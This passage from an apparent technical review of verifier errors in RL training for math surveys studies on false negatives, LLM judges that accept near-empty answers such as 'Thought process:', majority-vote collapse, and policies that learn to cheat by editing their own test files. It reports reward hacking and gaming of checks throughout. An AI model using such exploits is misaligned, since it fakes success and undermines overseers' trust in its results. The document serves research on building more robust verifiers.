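| Skywork-OR1 (harder math) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, so a checker that was adequate at the start of a run may reject a larger share of correct answers by the end.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at rejections. They sampled four responses to each problem in a dataset of more than 250,000, kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed the Prime rule checker, and had two language models re-mark them. Both models judged 87,000 of them correct, or 38.5%. This is a fraction of rejections (m in the audit), although the abstract describes it as the fraction of all responses that suffer false negatives. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses had a boxed answer,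 the false-negative rate would be about 10%, in line with the recall figures above. The most common causes were natural language in an answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

A checker's configuration can matter as much as the choice of checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, both settings of the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In the library's default LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after an expression could be enough to cause one. Because the rewrites were constructed, these rates don't predict how often a policy would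 run into the problem, but they show why an audit has to use the same checker configuration as the training run.

Xin also found that one configuration produces false positives because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. This is less serious than accepting an empty response, because a policy could exploit it only by getting very close to the right number. It would still matter for counting problems with large answers, where off-by-one errors are common.

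The same configuration returned no verdict on 12.7% of the inputs because it crashed or timed out. In a training log, a crash that earns zero reward looks the same as a wrong answer.

### How false negatives cap the training reward

Let a be true accuracy, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. Then

training reward = a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, α is zero and the reward cannot exceed 1 − β. With the recall of 0.78 in the table, even a policy that solved every problem would level off at 78%, and in the training log it would look as if the base model had reached its limit.

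The rejected half of the audit reveals this cap, but m can rise even when the verifier hasn't changed. With the false-negative rate β fixed at 22%, correct answers make up 25% of rejections when the policy is 60% accurate and 81% when it is 95% accurate, because fewer wrong answers are left to reject. β is therefore the quantity to compare over time.

In practice the cap varies by problem, because the errors are concentrated on problems whose answers are hard to match. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B models on difficult problems, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives on average. Early in training, the rule checker marked no rollout correct for 50% of the problems, while the language-model graders marked none correct for 35%. So for 15% of the problems, false negatives left every rollout in the group with the same reward, and therefore no learning signal.

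When a verifier rejects correct answers, the lost training signal can lower true accuracy as well as the reward. Huang and colleagues recovered some of these false negatives by having a small language model re-check answers the rules had rejected, and average benchmark accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The gap did not close with more training.

### What model judges accept

Model-based verifiers tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues (2025) on MATH-500, where a rule checker had a false-positive rate of zero and a false-negative rate of 10.4%, while a language-model verifier had rates of 33.6% and 16.2%. Exceptions include a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

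Some judges accept responses with almost nothing in them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", to judges that could see both the question and the reference answer. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Larger models were not always harder to fool, as Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B but more than tripled it for Qwen2.5-7B.

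Huang and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their tests, the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time. The difference probably comes from their prompt for untrained judges, which left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the 72B model's false-positive rate on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and changing either one calls for a new audit.

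Formal proof checkers have neither weakness, but translating a problem into a formal statement can introduce errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, so a valid proof established nothing, and others were impossible to prove. A system that automatically translated answers into Lean before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%, well below that of ordinary answer matching. For a run with formal rewards, the strong checker should therefore compare the formal statement with the original problem and leave checking the proof to Lean.

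### Judges inside the training loop

The best evidence of how these errors affect training comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with several verifiers, including some that combined rules with a model.

| Training verifier | Average on six benchmarks | AIME 2024 | Training reward against GPT-4o's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 15.3 | Close throughout |
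| Rules and an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | 20.4 | Close throughout |
| Rules and a fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 17.8 | Separated at about step 450 |
| Rules and xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier | Not reported | 21.7 | Within 0.004 throughout |

(The first three rows are each run's best checkpoint, so they hide the later collapse of the third.)

Fine-tuning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that the rules rejected, but this was the verifier that the policy hacked. Hacking also occurred on Skywork-OR1, where the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at step 400 and the best average score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone. On general science, hacking occurred after about 200 steps.

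A policy won't necessarily exploit a weakness in its verifier. The untrained verifier in the second row accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time in a separate test, yet the run that used it showed no sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the weakness. Chance may also matter, because training can only reinforce an exploit after it has appeared in a rollout.

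Other policies have learned to exploit a judge even though nobody planted an error in it or showed them how. Zhao and colleagues began their work after a run collapsed under a Qwen2.5-72B judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy wrote openers such as "Solution" with no solution after them. Gupta and Joshi report that "Thought Process:" made up 94.26% of that policy's outputs. They also describe *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which 5 of 10 training seeds on MATH collapsed under a yes-or-no judge, mostly to empty outputs within about 170 steps. Since only half the seeds collapsed, a clean audit of one run does not show that other runs of the same recipe will be clean.

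Anyone who read ten late rollouts would notice hacking this crude. The 200-response sample is for finding wrong responses that the verifier accepted and that look like real attempts, such as a plausible solution with a wrong number in it.

### When the policy's own majority sets the reward

Majority voting, which Rahman and colleagues used in the science run that collapsed, rewards a rollout for matching the most common answer in its group. Suppose eight rollouts on the number of divisors of 360 give 12, 12, 18, 20, 22, 24, 30 and 36. The most common answer is 12, but the correct answer is 24. The verifier wrongly accepts the two 12s and wrongly rejects the 24, but it correctly rejects the other five answers, so five of the eight rewards are right.

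The method can work at first because most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an early run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. In the example with eight rollouts, however, the update makes the wrong answer, 12, more common. Once all eight rollouts answer 12, the training reward is 100% even though every reward is wrong.

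*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared majority-vote rewards with ordinary training on reference answers. The two matched at first. As training continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising while validation performance and reward accuracy fell at every hyperparameter setting tested. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of the paper's runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. They also cite a run from another group in which rollout accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as training reward rose.

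Majority voting can still help on small datasets or in short runs. But its reward curve is a very poor measure of accuracy, so any run that uses it needs periodic grading against at least some reference answers.

### The exploitation rate

The hacked share describes everything that the policy currently gets accepted, including answers it could already produce before training. When a run starts with many sound answers, a new exploit changes this total slowly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a more sensitive measure for their rubric experiments, the share of newly earned credit that a panel of judges rejects. They call it the exploitation rate:

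exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sum runs over every criterion for every evaluation prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Requiring unanimity makes the estimate conservative.

A math problem with one final answer is a rubric with a single criterion. N is 1 if the verifier rejected the problem's response at the last checkpoint and accepts the new response at this one, and J is 1 if the strong checker marks the new response wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 responses at one checkpoint, and 30 of those are wrong. At the next checkpoint it accepts responses to 60 new problems and rejects 20 it had accepted before, for a total of 640. If 24 of the 60 new acceptances are wrong, the exploitation rate is 40%, but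 the hacked share has risen only from 5% to about 8%.

The exploitation rate can overstate hacking, especially when each checkpoint supplies one random response per problem, because it counts problems whose results change by chance. Suppose a policy has stopped changing. It solves each of 90 problems 99% of the time, and on each of 10 others it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 20% of the time. Only 2.2% of accepted answers are wrong. But from one checkpoint to the next, an average of 0.89 of the 90 problems and 1.6 of the 10 go from rejected to accepted, so the expected exploitation rate is 1.6 / (0.89 + 1.6) = 64%.

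The trend is therefore more informative than the level. In medicine, the rate was well above zero under both of Mahmoud and colleagues' training verifiers, but it rose only under the weak one. They trained one seed per setting, so the size of the trend is uncertain too. In math, you can reduce the flipping by sampling several responses per problem and counting a problem as newly accepted only when its acceptance rate has clearly risen.

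The kinds of mistake carry over to math as well. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found that in 36% of them, the verifier had given credit for meeting only part of a requirement. The math equivalent would be a judge that accepts one of two roots when the problem asks for all solutions. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so in their runs, early errors would have been a good guide to later ones.

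### Who checks the strong checker?

A strong checker makes errors too, and they matter most when the verifier is good. Suppose the checker passes 15% of wrong answers and fails 2% of correct ones. If the true hacked share is 1%, it will flag 2.8% of accepted responses, and 70% of those flags will be mistakes. With known error rates, one can correct the estimate:

q = (flagged share − 0.02) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.02)

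In the worked example, the correction changes 5% to 3.6% and 29% to 32.5%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The correction assumes that the checker's error rates are the same at both checkpoints, which is doubtful if the policy has learned an exploit that the checker also misses.

A verifier can agree closely with human graders and still be exploitable. Zhao and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 between GPT-4o and human graders on 500 ordinary responses, yet the same model accepted 14.6% of their near-empty responses on average, and 53.6% in the worst case. Such tricks are rare in ordinary responses, so they hardly affect the kappa. GPT-4o did catch the exploit in Huang and colleagues' run, but it may not do as well with another prompt or another exploit.

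A better test is to include answers in the batch that are already known to be right or wrong. Xin's method produces these easily from reference answers. The checker should accept a reference answer that has been rewritten without changing its value, and reject one whose value has been changed by one. The batch should also include a few near-empty responses and examples of any odd pattern that has become common in the late rollouts.

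Several checkers are safer than one, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that, for this reason, nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes. They also describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that fooled the stronger judge meant to evaluate them. A strong checker should therefore come from a different model family than the verifier and should not be used in training.

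Wrong reference answers are a separate problem. In Huang and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, so it would approve a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference. Xu and colleagues' two graders flagged three questions with incorrect references in their data. To look for more, one can have a strong model solve each sampled problem without seeing the reference, then have a person review the cases where its answer and the reference disagree.

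People should also read the responses that decide the result. In the worked example, these are the 68 accepted responses that the checker marked wrong and about 50 randomly chosen ones that it passed. Xu and colleagues did a similar check for false negatives. They read 200 of the rejected responses that both models had called correct and found one mistake.

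## Judging whether those errors could cause the plateau

An audit measures how often the verifier is wrong, but not whether training will make those errors more common. One policy can keep improving while another stalls or collapses, even if their verifiers have the same error rate. The outcome depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors

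Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong response with the same probability α and rejects any correct one with the same probability β. A correct response then earns 1 − β on average, and a wrong one earns α. The difference is Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − α − β

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, correct and wrong responses earn the same on average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. On average, a correct response gets an advantage J/σ higher than a wrong one, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Let w be the probability that the policy gets a problem wrong, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model,

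dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, the policy gets the problem wrong less and less often, and if J is below zero, it ends up always getting it wrong. The size of J only affects the speed. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1.

The model also predicts that when the verifier has random false negatives, the remaining error eventually shrinks like 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. Halving the error then requires training for twice as long in total, instead of about 1.4 times as long. In this theory, random false negatives never halt learning, but late in a run they could slow it enough to look like a plateau.

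To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, starting from 12.8% accuracy.

| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
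| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The directions match the theory. The endpoints are less certain, because the runs with lower J were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know whether they would have caught up. The formula also accounts for the difference between the two rows with J = 0.3. At 13% accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives.

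In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance when they trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks. They sometimes reversed every test result in a group of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation score stayed within one point of the clean runs, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a loss of nearly three points is still possible. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign if f is below one half.

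Even when errors are random, their effect depends on more than their rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed single rollouts at a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 with no errors. They ran the single-rollout setting with only two seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also say that their random flips don't model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

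### Errors with a pattern

Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of response. J doesn't show this because it averages over all wrong responses. If one wrong response in a hundred contains a certain word, and the verifier accepts anything with that word, then α is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But a wrong response containing the word gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one. If the policy learns to use the word every time, α rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

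The audit example from the previous section has the same problem. Its error rates give J ≈ 0.82 at the early checkpoint and J ≈ 0.4 at the late one. Both are well above zero, so the theory of random errors would predict steady improvement, but estimated accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. J at the start of a run is therefore a poor forecast when the policy can affect the error rate. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but kept them fixed in their experiments.

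### Planted errors in decimal sums

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied patterned verifier errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute every correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They chose the difficulty so that both models started with a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an error-free verifier. The models made only one pass through the data, so memorisation can't explain the results.

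The researchers then planted errors in the exact verifier. Some errors flipped its verdicts at random. Others made it accept near misses, accept any response containing a chosen word, or reject correct answers written in a particular format. The table gives single-answer accuracy on 500 new problems, marked by the exact verifier without the planted errors.

| Training verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
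|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
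| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Delay means that true accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends up close to it. In the plateau runs, true accuracy levels off well below that run, and in the collapsing runs it eventually falls. The label "delay" fits one case only loosely, because OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

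Near misses can cause a plateau because getting close to the right value is easier than getting it exactly right. The policy soon gets close almost every time, and by about step 50 the verifier accepts nearly all of its wrong answers. Almost every rollout then earns the reward, so in most groups all the rewards are the same and GRPO gets almost no learning signal. By this point J has fallen close to zero, but only because the policy has learned to produce near misses.

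The stalled policies could still solve most of the problems. With the "Certainly" verifier, Qwen solved 90.0% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after error-free training. The reward had stopped making its correct answers more likely. Some of the earlier gain may have come from less random sampling, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

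The three outcomes recurred across three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, which supports the explanation.

### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

The policies learned the kind of response that the accepted word normally appears in, rather than just inserting the word into their usual solutions. "Certainly" normally opens an ordinary worked solution, so the policy kept doing arithmetic, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 when the answer was 79.637.

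Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. Take all the responses that contain a pattern t, call this set S_t, and average the advantages they would get from an exact verifier:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

If half of each group is correct, a correct response has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one has −1. If responses with a pattern are right 60% of the time, the pattern then has C = 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A negative C means responses with the pattern are right less often than the rest.

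They sampled OLMo 9,216 times before training and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of its responses. They then trained 51 models, each with a verifier that accepted a different phrase. Of these phrases, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 had a negative one. Four of the runs show the main pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
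|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Correct working that uses the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Correct working that uses the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeating the prompt |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct working without the phrase |

A phrase that tends to appear in good work spreads even if it starts out fairly rare, because training on correct answers also makes the phrase more common. The verifier then accepts the policy's wrong answers too, and accuracy levels off. A phrase that tends to appear in bad work has to start out more common to spread. The last two rows have nearly the same conditional advantage, but a phrase at 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups of four, while one at 5.9% appears in about 22%. The rarer phrase died out as correct answers became more common.

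The evidence for this is good but limited. Each phrase had one run, 18 of the runs ended before the planned 300 steps, and the starting frequencies covered a narrow range. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an exploit that starts in one response out of ten thousand.

Other experiments in the same paper show that the starting error rate is a poor predictor of the result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier allowed only those above the right value or only those below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the policy to overshoot or undershoot.

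Whether a verifier error does harm also depends on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that ruined the other two models did not harm it. Accepting near misses hurt it more, because it could already produce them. Its accuracy fell at every tolerance tested except one part in ten thousand, where it levelled off. Xin found this tolerance in one configuration of a real checker.

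An exploit also has to work reliably to cause a plateau. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

False negatives are usually easier for a model to work around. In one extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved. Changing style doesn't help, though, if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of problem. Egashira and colleagues argue that accuracy on those problems would level off, because the policy gets no useful signal from them.

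### Does training amplify errors or inherit them?

Some researchers think training amplifies accepted errors that nobody planted. Others think the policy inherits these errors from the base model and their share of accepted responses hardly changes. Dymetman's ideal optimum fits this second view because it keeps the base model's proportions among accepted responses.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides strong evidence for inheritance in short runs. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criteria before collecting the data. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds for each of two verifiers. One verifier ran the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other ran about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

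The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out tasks, where the policies trained with more tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Under the weak tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow when Zhang doubled the length of training either. For nine of the 11 persistent errors Zhang picked, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

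Zhang audited all 2,821 of those programs and confirmed errors in 48%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, so the true hacked share was probably about 7%. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for more capable policies or much longer runs.

Before training, Zhang ran a check that is useful for any run, sampling the base model 16 times per task and finding which accepted programs failed the extra tests. The results predicted well which tasks would produce accepted errors during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

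Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw strong amplification in *Countdown-Code*. In their task, the policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy writes both the solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the target or making the test always return true. Only two of the eight models they trained directly with RL learned to cheat.

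They then took models that hadn't cheated and, before the RL stage, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. The examples had all passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several learned to within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B, given the same examples, hardly ever did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run, cheating stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. This is convincing evidence that a few bad examples can lead a model to start cheating during RL.

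Training can amplify a hack that nobody planted. In the logic-puzzle runs from Gupta and Joshi's survey, models began listing labels instead of finding the rule. That strategy works on every puzzle, just as editing the test file works on every problem in Countdown-Code. The accepted errors in Zhang's study, by contrast, were task-specific.

### How many problems accept the same error

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that this difference may explain the conflicting results. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Each response had to be one of the 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the probability of every response exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one of the 99 possible wrong answers to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer,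 from one to all 64, while the verifier's error rate stayed the same.

Before training, the hacked share averaged about 13% across problems. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy was 97.4%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% and accuracy was 84.0%. The 16% has a standard error of 5 points, so it isn't clearly above the initial 13%. The effect was much larger with sampled GRPO, where the hacked share rose by 66 points when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer.

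The cause is that all the problems share one set of weights. Suppose a share u of the problems accepts the wrong answer "37", and the policy's overall acceptance rate is p. On a problem that accepts it, "37" earns 1 − p more than average, so the update makes it more likely. On a problem that rejects it, "37" earns p less than average, and the update makes it less likely. If the policy gives "37" equally often on every problem, and each update carries over equally to the others, the total push is proportional to

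u(1 − p) − (1 − u)p = u − p

At an acceptance rate of 60%, training would therefore amplify an error that works on 80% of problems and suppress one that works on 10%. Once the acceptance rate passes 80%, training would also suppress the first error. It would always amplify an error that works on every problem.

The formula is only a rough guide, because Li, Pandey and Chen found other effects of about the same size. The learning rate also matters, and at high rates even an error that worked on only one problem became more common. But when they gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference. This is good evidence that shared weights are responsible for that number's usual effect.

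Which errors a verifier fix removes can greatly affect accuracy. One experiment started from a model that made both kinds of error and compared two fixes that removed the same number of accepted errors. The first removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 problems, and the second removed 64 separate wrong answers, one from each problem. The first fix led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at the learning rate selected by the experiment's usual rule, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate.

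Li, Pandey and Chen present their explanation of the earlier studies as a hypothesis, and they haven't tested it on full-size language models. It also doesn't fit those studies perfectly, since Zhang's task-specific errors stayed level, whereas those in the multiplication task became rarer. Rahman and colleagues' corrupted labels fit better, because each wrong label affected only one problem and most models tolerated 30% corruption. The known collapses under math judges also fit, because an answer like "{" or "Thought process:" can earn reward on any problem.

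### Faults in checking the reasoning

Most of these experiments could check only the final result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can also check the model's reasons. The model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action and names the features of the case that mattered, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out which features decided each one.

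They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with various faulty verifiers, and used the exact program to score every rollout. True reward started at 0.731. Training with the exact program raised it to 0.871 on average. The faulty verifiers led to four kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Example of a fault | Final true reward (two seeds where given) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | The policy named more and more features, relevant or not |
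| Signal starvation | Checks only the decision | 0.714 | Every rollout soon earned full reward, and 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| Dilution | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 | Every step had some signal, but much of it was wrong |
| No harm | Uses a rule set with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | The verifier still ranked most explanations correctly |

The first two outcomes would both give a high training reward with poor true performance, but only padding is an exploit. In the starved run, the verifier was too easy to satisfy. A math verifier that checks only the final answer could have the same effect on reasoning, because once the answers are right, better steps earn no extra reward.

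Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the outcomes with an audit that needs no training, plus a short pilot run to see how quickly the reward saturates. The audit measures selection error, how often the verifier prefers the worse of two responses, with ties counting as half. It also records whether the verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. Per unit of selection error, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

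The size of this effect didn't replicate. In the original runs, padding lowered true reward by about 0.22 compared with exact training. In ten runs with different software and models, it lowered true reward every time, but by only 0.02 to 0.10. The drop was larger than two standard errors in seven of the ten.

The selection error also adds less information in ordinary math training. If an answer is either right or wrong and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, the selection error is (α + β)/2, or (1 − J)/2, so it has the same weakness as J when measured on ordinary responses. It is more useful to test the verifier on responses that a policy might drift toward, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with padded and incomplete explanations.

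### How much of this evidence comes from math

Rad and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues, and Zhang all trained models on Python, and the logic puzzles and access rules aren't math either. Countdown-Code involves arithmetic, but the policy cheats by editing files, which it couldn't do with an ordinary math verifier. The multiplication study is about math, but it uses a tiny network and planted errors. The decimal sums are the closest match, since full-size language models wrote out solutions and a verifier marked the answers. But those errors were also planted, and the problems were far easier than competition math.

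Khalifa and colleagues' claim that nobody has studied naturally occurring reward hacking in math pipelines is fair for exact answer matching but too strong for math training in general. Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both saw policies exploit model-based judges on math problems when the researchers had not planted an error. Those runs collapsed, so they are weak evidence about a policy that merely stalls. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies doesn't fill this gap, because they present drift in verifiers with a reference answer only as a hypothesis.

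### Three questions about an audited error

If the same kind of error already appears in responses from an early checkpoint, the policy can reach it and training can reinforce it. Finding no examples is weaker evidence, because even with none in 1,000 responses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is frequent enough for training to reinforce the error. A policy may also become capable of an exploit it couldn't use before. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replications, padding did no clear harm to a weakly prepared model but did hurt the same model after better preparation.

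Submitting the accepted response, or another that uses the same trick, to the verifier on a few hundred other problems shows whether the error recurs. A judge that accepts an empty solution will probably do so on many of them, whereas a wrong reference answer affects only one problem. Errors confined to single problems still lower true accuracy, but they can't cause a plateau unless the share of hacked responses grows.

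To see whether an error pattern conflicts with correct work, one can have the strong checker mark early responses to the same problems, with and without the pattern, and compare how often they are right. This gives a simple estimate of the conditional advantage. An error that accompanies mostly sound work can hold accuracy at a plateau, while one that replaces the work should make accuracy fall. If the audit finds mostly empty answers but accuracy has stayed flat, the next thing to check is whether the audit and the accuracy curve used the same kind of problems.

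For some common errors, the evidence suggests these answers:

| Error found in the audit | Can the policy reach it? | Does it recur? | Does it conflict with correct work? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts an opening phrase with no solution | Yes, once a rollout contains it | On most problems | Yes | Collapse |
| Checker accepts near misses | Often from the start | Where answers are decimals or large numbers | Partly | Plateau, or a decline if the policy is already close |
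| Judge accepts one of two required roots | Often | On problems that ask for all solutions | Partly | Plateau on those problems |
| Reference answer is wrong | Only if the policy makes the same mistake | No | On that problem | Little change unless such labels are common |
| Checker rejects a valid notation | Often from the start | Wherever the notation appears | No | Delay while the policy changes notation |

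Timing is a further check. If an error caused the plateau, its share of accepted responses should have started to rise before accuracy levelled off. If the share rose only afterwards, something else probably stopped the improvement.

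## Testing whether training added new capability

Training can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new, even when measurement is sound, the training signal works and few errors are accepted. It may only sharpen the base model, making answers it could already reach more likely. Accuracy then levels off once those answers are about as likely as training can make them. The reward curve can't show this, because a newly learned method and an old one used more often earn the same reward. The usual test gives the base model and the trained policy many attempts at each problem and compares how many problems each can solve.

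### Estimating pass@k

One could draw exactly k responses to each problem and see whether any is correct, but this gives only a yes or a no, which is a noisy estimate of pass@k. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate what fraction of all possible sets of k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the ratio is the fraction of sets that contain only wrong responses. With n = 64, c = 2 and k = 16,

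C(62, 16) / C(64, 16) = (48 × 47) / (64 × 63) ≈ 0.56

and pass@16 is about 0.44. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/64, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.40. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

The proper estimator is still noisy when correct responses are rare. One correct response in 64 would have given an estimate of 0.25, and three would have given 0.58. Drawing many more than k responses reduces the noise.

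### Reading curves that cross

Suppose the base model has a 5% success rate on each problem in a set, while the trained policy has a 90% success rate on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts k | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

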